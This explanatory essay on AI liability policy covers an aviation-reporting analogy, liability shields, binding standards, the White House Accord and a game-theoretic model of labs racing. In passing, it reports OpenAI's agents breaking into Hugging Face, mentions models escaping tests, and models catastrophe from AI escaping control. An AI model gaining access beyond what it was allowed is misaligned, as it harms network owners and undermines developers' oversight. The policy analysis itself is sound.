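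In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a hillside, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. Under this Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of an incident. NASA's analysts can call the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, remove other identifying details and add the account to a public database. If a danger looks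 urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever can fix it.

The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the violation another way, it can still put the violation on record, but it won't fine pilots or suspend their licences if they reported to NASA within ten days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The protection excludes accidents, crimes and cases that show a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent. It also doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing.

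People now send in about 100,000 reports a year, so the protection evidently persuades many to report. It is much harder to show that the system has prevented crashes, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, including better aircraft and cockpit warning systems. NASA also cautions that because the reports are voluntary, they can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs.

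### Why the same bargain is harder for AI developers

Air traffic controllers can see when a pilot strays from an assigned altitude, and the FAA may follow up whether or not the pilot reports it, so immunity for reporting is valuable to the pilot. A developer whose model misbehaves in an internal test may be the only one who knows, so it has little reason to report in exchange for immunity from a penalty it wasn't going to face. Protected reporting therefore works best alongside audits or whistleblowers that make discovery likely.

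The FAA also controls the penalty that pilots fear most, whereas AI developers worry more about private lawsuits, investors and bad publicity. The White House task force has urged limits on regulatory liability, which would resemble the pilots' bargain but would not affect private lawsuits.

Anonymity would be difficult as well. Hundreds of thousands of people fly, repair or direct aircraft in the United States, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so readers could identify the company within a day from a detailed account of a model escaping a test. AI also lacks a body like NASA, which receives aviation safety reports but does not enforce aviation rules. California's emergency office can forward AI reports to other agencies, and New York's office enforces part of the law.

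A version for AI could still borrow the exclusions. It might protect a developer that promptly reported a false tip or a mistaken visa application, but leave it fully liable for injuries and deliberate misconduct. Courts could refuse to admit the report as evidence but let victims prove the same facts from other records, so that a developer couldn't keep those facts out of court by reporting them.

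### Three shields with different conditions

Some proposals go further and protect developers from lawsuits over the harm itself, provided that they meet certain conditions.

| Proposal | Harm covered | Main condition | Protection ends if | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, or help with weapons of mass destruction | Publish safety and transparency reports | The developer acted intentionally or recklessly | Proposed; not part of the Illinois safety law |
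| Ball's proposal | Harm from misuse by others | Pass yearly audits by a licensed private body | The developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or lost its certificate | A proposal; the related SB 813 stalled in 2025 |
| Federal RISE Act | Errors when professionals use AI to serve clients | Publish the model's documentation and design instructions | The developer was reckless or committed fraud or wilful misconduct | Introduced in June 2025; not law |

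SB 3444 covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. OpenAI supported it in April 2026, arguing that it focuses on the most serious risks without keeping AI from people and businesses, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The protection would lapse if Congress passed an overlapping law. By June, Illinois legislators had passed a separate frontier safety bill, SB 315, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

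Meeting the condition for protection mostly shows that a developer has published the required reports. A developer that skipped the $10 million precaution because it never looked for the fault would probably not be legally reckless, so it could publish its reports and owe nothing for a $1 billion accident. The same developer could owe full damages for a $900 million accident, so a safeguard that reduced the damage from $1 billion to $900 million could cost it $900 million.

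Meeting Dean Ball's condition would come closer to proving that a developer took care. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers that volunteer. Certified developers couldn't be sued for harm caused by people who misuse their models. They would remain liable for their own use of a model, so this protection wouldn't have covered OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

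Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners aren't held liable for their customers' frauds. He also argues that plaintiffs sue the party with the most money. One of his examples is Manus, an AI agent whose lack of safeguards raised concern. A Chinese start-up built it on models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If Manus injured someone in America, he thinks, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed. A careful developer could plausibly end up paying for harm caused by a reckless deployer in this way. The telephone comparison is weaker, because a phone company can't tell that a caller is committing fraud, while a model can often recognise a dangerous request and refuse it.

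Developers might choose the most lenient auditor. To discourage this, Ball would have the commission revoke a negligent auditor's licence, which would remove the shield from all of that auditor's clients. A careful developer would have good reason to avoid a lax auditor, but it could lose its protection because of an accident at another company with the same auditor.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a similar system of licensed private bodies. As introduced, it would have made certification a defence in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage, whereas Ball's proposal limited the defence to cases of misuse. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill. It stalled in the state senate's appropriations committee in May 2025.

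The RISE Act, from the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other professionals rely on their systems. Developers would have to document known failures and update that documentation within 30 days of discovering a new one. That would help a radiologist decide when to distrust the tool, but a developer that never tests has few known failures to document. Professionals would still be liable for malpractice, so more of the blame would fall on them.

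Paperwork can even hide a lack of care. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, formal compliance had let operators in Japan's nuclear industry overlook "uncomfortable knowledge". They still suggest using a cap on liability to persuade AI companies to adopt thorough documentation, including a record of how each company weighed its risks.

### How accurate a shield has to be

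Suppose a shield gives complete protection, and only careful developers can meet its condition. In the $1 billion example, the careful developer pays only the $10 million for its precaution, while a solvent reckless rival expects to pay $20 million. If documents costing $500,000 satisfy the condition instead, both developers can qualify. The careful one then pays $10.5 million and the reckless one pays $500,000, so the $10 million advantage shifts from the careful developer to the reckless one.

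Real audits would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If careful developers always pass, skipping the precaution becomes cheaper than taking it once a reckless developer has more than an even chance of passing. But a shield can make matters worse at much lower pass rates, because the existing rules already give the careful developer some advantage over a solvent rival whose harms victims can trace. A shield added to strict liability improves the careful developer's position only if reckless developers pass less than a quarter of the time. Under negligence, they must pass less than one time in eight if courts wrongly blame the careful developer for half of its accidents. If courts make no mistakes, any chance of a reckless developer passing weakens the careful developer's position.

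Even a perfect shield can't close the gap with the rival that has only $100 million in assets.

A rebuttable presumption is less drastic. The court assumes that a developer that met the condition took reasonable care, but lets the victim prove otherwise. Suppose the reckless developer always qualifies, and its victims overcome the presumption 60% of the time. The developer expects to pay $12 million, which is still more than the $10 million the precaution costs. If victims succeed only 40% of the time, the developer expects to pay $8 million and skips the precaution.

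The presumption therefore depends on victims getting the evidence. It would work better if developers had to keep records, as they would under the Future of Life Institute's product bill, and lost the presumption if they couldn't produce them. A careful developer would still have to pay lawyers to defend the presumption, and Ball expects that some companies wouldn't volunteer for audits in return for so little. He suggests a compromise: certified developers would get full protection for smaller harms, perhaps those below $500 million, and only a presumption above that. Victims of the $1 billion accident could then still try to prove that the developer had been careless, whereas SB 3444 would require them to show that it had been reckless.

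## Setting binding minimum standards or agreeing to slow down

A binding minimum standard would require every developer to take the $10 million precaution before releasing its system. Under liability alone, a developer can skip the precaution and risk paying damages later. In the race described earlier, two solvent developers skipped the precaution because each feared losing sales to the other. If the law makes both of them wait, neither gets a head start, and each expects to pay $15 million instead of $20 million.

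A standard also affects a developer that could never pay for the harm it might cause. Under strict liability, the solvent careful developer expected to pay $13 million more than its reckless rival with $100 million in assets. If both must take the precaution, the gap falls to $4.5 million, which remains only because the solvent developer has more assets. Under negligence, the gap disappears if courts clear developers that took care.

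The drawback of binding standards is that a regulator has to choose the precaution in advance, while a court can look back at an accident knowing what went wrong. If the regulator requires $10 million of tests that prevent nothing, every developer wastes the money.

### What a standard needs

Inspectors can't enforce a rule that only requires developers to "test thoroughly". They could check that a developer tested for six months, but the developer might have spent that time on easy tests. A limit on what a model can do is easier to measure, though someone has to decide where to set it. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on the hacking test that Moonshot used, so a maximum score of 85% would have allowed it.

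The penalty also has to come before the harm. If its rival waits, the developer with $100 million gains $58.5 million by skipping the precaution, including the extra sales. A regulator that inspected half of all releases would need a fine of more than $117 million to deter the developer, which is more than it has. Inspecting every release and blocking untested ones would work however little money the developer had. That is feasible for the most advanced models, because few companies make them.

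The American government already examines some models before release. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. An executive order soon afterwards set up a 30-day review. A draft had proposed 90 days, but President Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports.

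The review is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that it has in practice become a licensing system, run in near-total secrecy and without authority from Congress. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies are unhappy that the government hasn't published the rules. A secret standard does little to help careful developers, because they can't tell how much testing is enough.

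### Promises that depend on rivals

Leading developers publish their own safety frameworks, but several reserve the right to relax their commitments if a rival is less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly announce the change. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

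Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy once had a clause much like OpenAI's. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its strictest response for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability that rivals already offered might not trigger that response.

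A sensible argument for these clauses is that withholding help from attackers protects few people if they can already get the same help from a rival's model. But this argument doesn't apply to accidents. A rival's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break into somebody's network, and in the worked example the precaution prevents $15 million of expected harm whatever the rival does.

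The clauses also make each promise weakest when competition is strongest. If every developer promises only to stay somewhat safer than the worst one, the worst one sets the standard for all of them. California's SB 53 doesn't prevent this, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and a developer that uses an exception written into its framework is still following it.

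### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to set up internal controls that monitor its models, assign a team to make sure the controls work, appoint an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to the following deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

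| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Create a team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene its board committee to check compliance |

The auditors have no date by which they must finish, so a company could meet all of these deadlines before its auditor had examined any models. The minimum standards are also internal, so each company could set its own. The White House did say that the controls should stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

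Outside auditors could still be useful. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before that break-in. Executives can overrule an internal team that reports to them, but an outside auditor can at least tell the board.

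The signed accord sets no consequences for companies that fail to comply, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, nevertheless spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, according to Gold and Talcott's *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (2026).

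The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to act anyway. It can act against companies over promises they make to consumers, including in blog posts, according to *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, which discusses similar pledges from 2023. Punishing a company for breaking the accord would stretch that power, since the companies made their promises to the government. Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

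Only companies that signed risk enforcement, even if the chance is small. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. A company that wants to avoid legal trouble may find it safest to promise less.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models why labs go faster than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is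 more likely to win it.

A lab that slows down gives safety research more time to catch up, which lowers the danger. Gan works out how much danger another month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it:

required reduction = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. *κ* is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

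With Gan's figures, a lab acting alone would accept a month's delay only if the delay reduced risk by about 8.3 points, on a scale where a 75% chance of catastrophe is about 139 points. Of that reduction, 7.5 points come from competition for the prize, 0.5 from each lab ignoring the losses its speed may inflict on the other two, and 0.25 from impatience. Under a common rule, the labs move together and count all their losses, so they would accept the same delay for a reduction of just 0.25 points.

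| Case | Computing spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |

The racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 69 under the unlimited common rule. Removing the competition for the prize first closes 91% of the gap between a 75% and a 6% chance of catastrophe. But if each lab already has to count all the harm its own research may do to the others, removing the competition closes only the remaining 39%. The two figures average 65%.

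These figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements, and the large role of the prize follows mostly from those assumptions. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, and chose *κ* so that the labs would spend half their computing on research. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the prize accounts for 44% of the gap on average. If the chance is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce a race at that speed. Still, in every case Gan reports, a common rule makes the labs much slower and safer.

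Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed. It could still reduce the danger by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of computing it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the labs would also respond by racing faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. A common rule with the same amount of safety work would bring the chance down to about 4%.

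### What one company can do alone

Anthropic has tested the idea of being the first to slow down. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Smaller-scale research continues.

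Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. One would expect a small effect when other companies keep working and Anthropic hasn't stopped its own research.

The estimate concerns only when dangerous AI arrives anywhere, but a delay can have other benefits. Six more weeks of work on security and alignment could make Anthropic's own next model safer, which would benefit people whom that model might have harmed, even if a rival's model arrived on schedule. But Anthropic bears the commercial cost of all six weeks, while the rest of the world gains less than half of that as extra time.

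A lab that made a much larger sacrifice would also achieve less by acting alone than under a common rule. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cuts its research to the common-rule level, the other two slow from 50% to only 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit bound all three.

Anthropic's example could matter more if it persuades others. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed, according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have signed an open letter asking for the means to pace development. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which rivals can watch and respond, suggests that such signals can help if companies can check one another's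 progress. But public agreement is easy to give, and in Gan's model a voluntary pledge to go slowly would collapse because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and agreeing to delay new models could look like a violation. AI companies have asked for an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, welcomed the slowdown but denied that it required suspending the law. He told the companies to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", Talking Points Memo reports.

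Sacks's reliance on liability would be reasonable if damages were enough to make developers wait. In the race example, they were enough only if courts awarded several times the harm and the developer could pay.

A blanket antitrust exemption may be unnecessary. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous abilities would probably carry less legal risk for companies than agreeing on when to release it or what to charge.

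If the government imposed the limit by law, the companies wouldn't need to agree on one. A post on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the view that the US government could already require American companies to pace development "with essentially no further preparation". But Trump opposes federal legislation, and a rule a president imposed without legislation might not survive a court challenge or the next election.

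### Who gains from a common limit

The companies asking for rules are mostly the industry's leaders. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it clause by clause. Critics suspect that the leaders want rules that keep newcomers out. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass AI safety laws without shielding leading companies from competition.

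The objection is sound where a standard has a fixed cost. A $10 million test costs 1% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion a year, and a third of revenue for one that earns $30 million. Exempting small companies would solve that problem, but it would also exempt the developers that liability deters least. It would be better for a public body to run the tests and charge according to revenue, and to require testing based on what a model can do.

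A limit on speed raises a harder problem, because if every company slows equally, the leader stays ahead. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. That is a safety argument for having fewer competitors when labs race, but it doesn't justify protecting incumbents under a common rule, which would remove most of the danger without reducing the number of labs.

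### When a weak standard backfires

A standard can also reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both companies can make the system safer, and a safer system earns more revenue, which they share.

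Suppose each unit of safety brings in $2 million, which the two companies split equally, and adding safety costs each company $1 million times the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each adds half a unit. The system ends up with one unit of safety, and each company earns $750,000.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 0.9 units of safety. The developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist must make up the difference. Safety falls from 1 unit to 0.9. The developer's profit rises to $900,000 and the specialist's falls to $90,000.

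Regulating both companies fixes this. If the developer must add at least 0.6 units of safety and the finished product must have 1.2, safety rises to 1.2 and each company earns $840,000. Both earn more than without regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

Tsoy doesn't find this backfiring effect in his own model. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of safety costs, competition between specialists and bargaining. In his model, a minimum standard for either the provider or the firms that use its system raises investment in safety, although a strict one may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Neither model has been tested on real companies, so the backfiring effect is just a possibility, but it is still a reason to be wary of rules that cover only deployers, such as hospitals and banks.

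### Developers outside the rule

A national standard may not reach foreign or open-weight developers. All six companies in the accord are American. If they slowed down and Moonshot didn't, they would lose some customers to Moonshot, which is the kind of loss the standard was meant to prevent.

A government could start by requiring public hospitals and agencies to buy or run only tested systems. The rule would cover foreign and open-weight models too, because the buyer has to obey it, and it would give careful developers a reliable customer. But a developer that doesn't want government business can ignore it, and government purchasing can also work against careful developers, as it did when the Pentagon refused to accept Anthropic's restrictions on how the military used Claude.

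A rule that sets conditions on access to the whole market is stronger. Suppose a foreign developer beyond the reach of American courts would save $10 million by skipping a required precaution and gain $50 million in sales by releasing early. It would take the precaution if losing access to the American market would cost it more than $60 million. Many open-weight developers earn little from the copies other people run, so the rule would also have to cover the cloud companies that host those models and the businesses that deploy them. It would not stop a criminal from running a downloaded copy at home.

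Publishing research could, in theory, slow a race. In Gan's model, if every lab shares all its findings immediately, none can get ahead, and they slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But real developers publish late and keep some work private. The model also leaves out people misusing AI, which is the main worry about published weights, and deals instead with AI escaping its developers' control.

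Only an international agreement could limit how developers in several countries train their models. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would do this by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. In Gan's model, adding labs makes a race more dangerous, so spreading power would be risky unless the limits on speed came first.

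Each government would also need a way to check that the others were complying, since a country that secretly sped up while its rivals waited would gain the most. This makes an agreement harder to achieve than purchasing rules or market conditions, which one country can introduce alone. Those measures would also give foreign developers a reason to meet the standard before their governments had agreed to anything.
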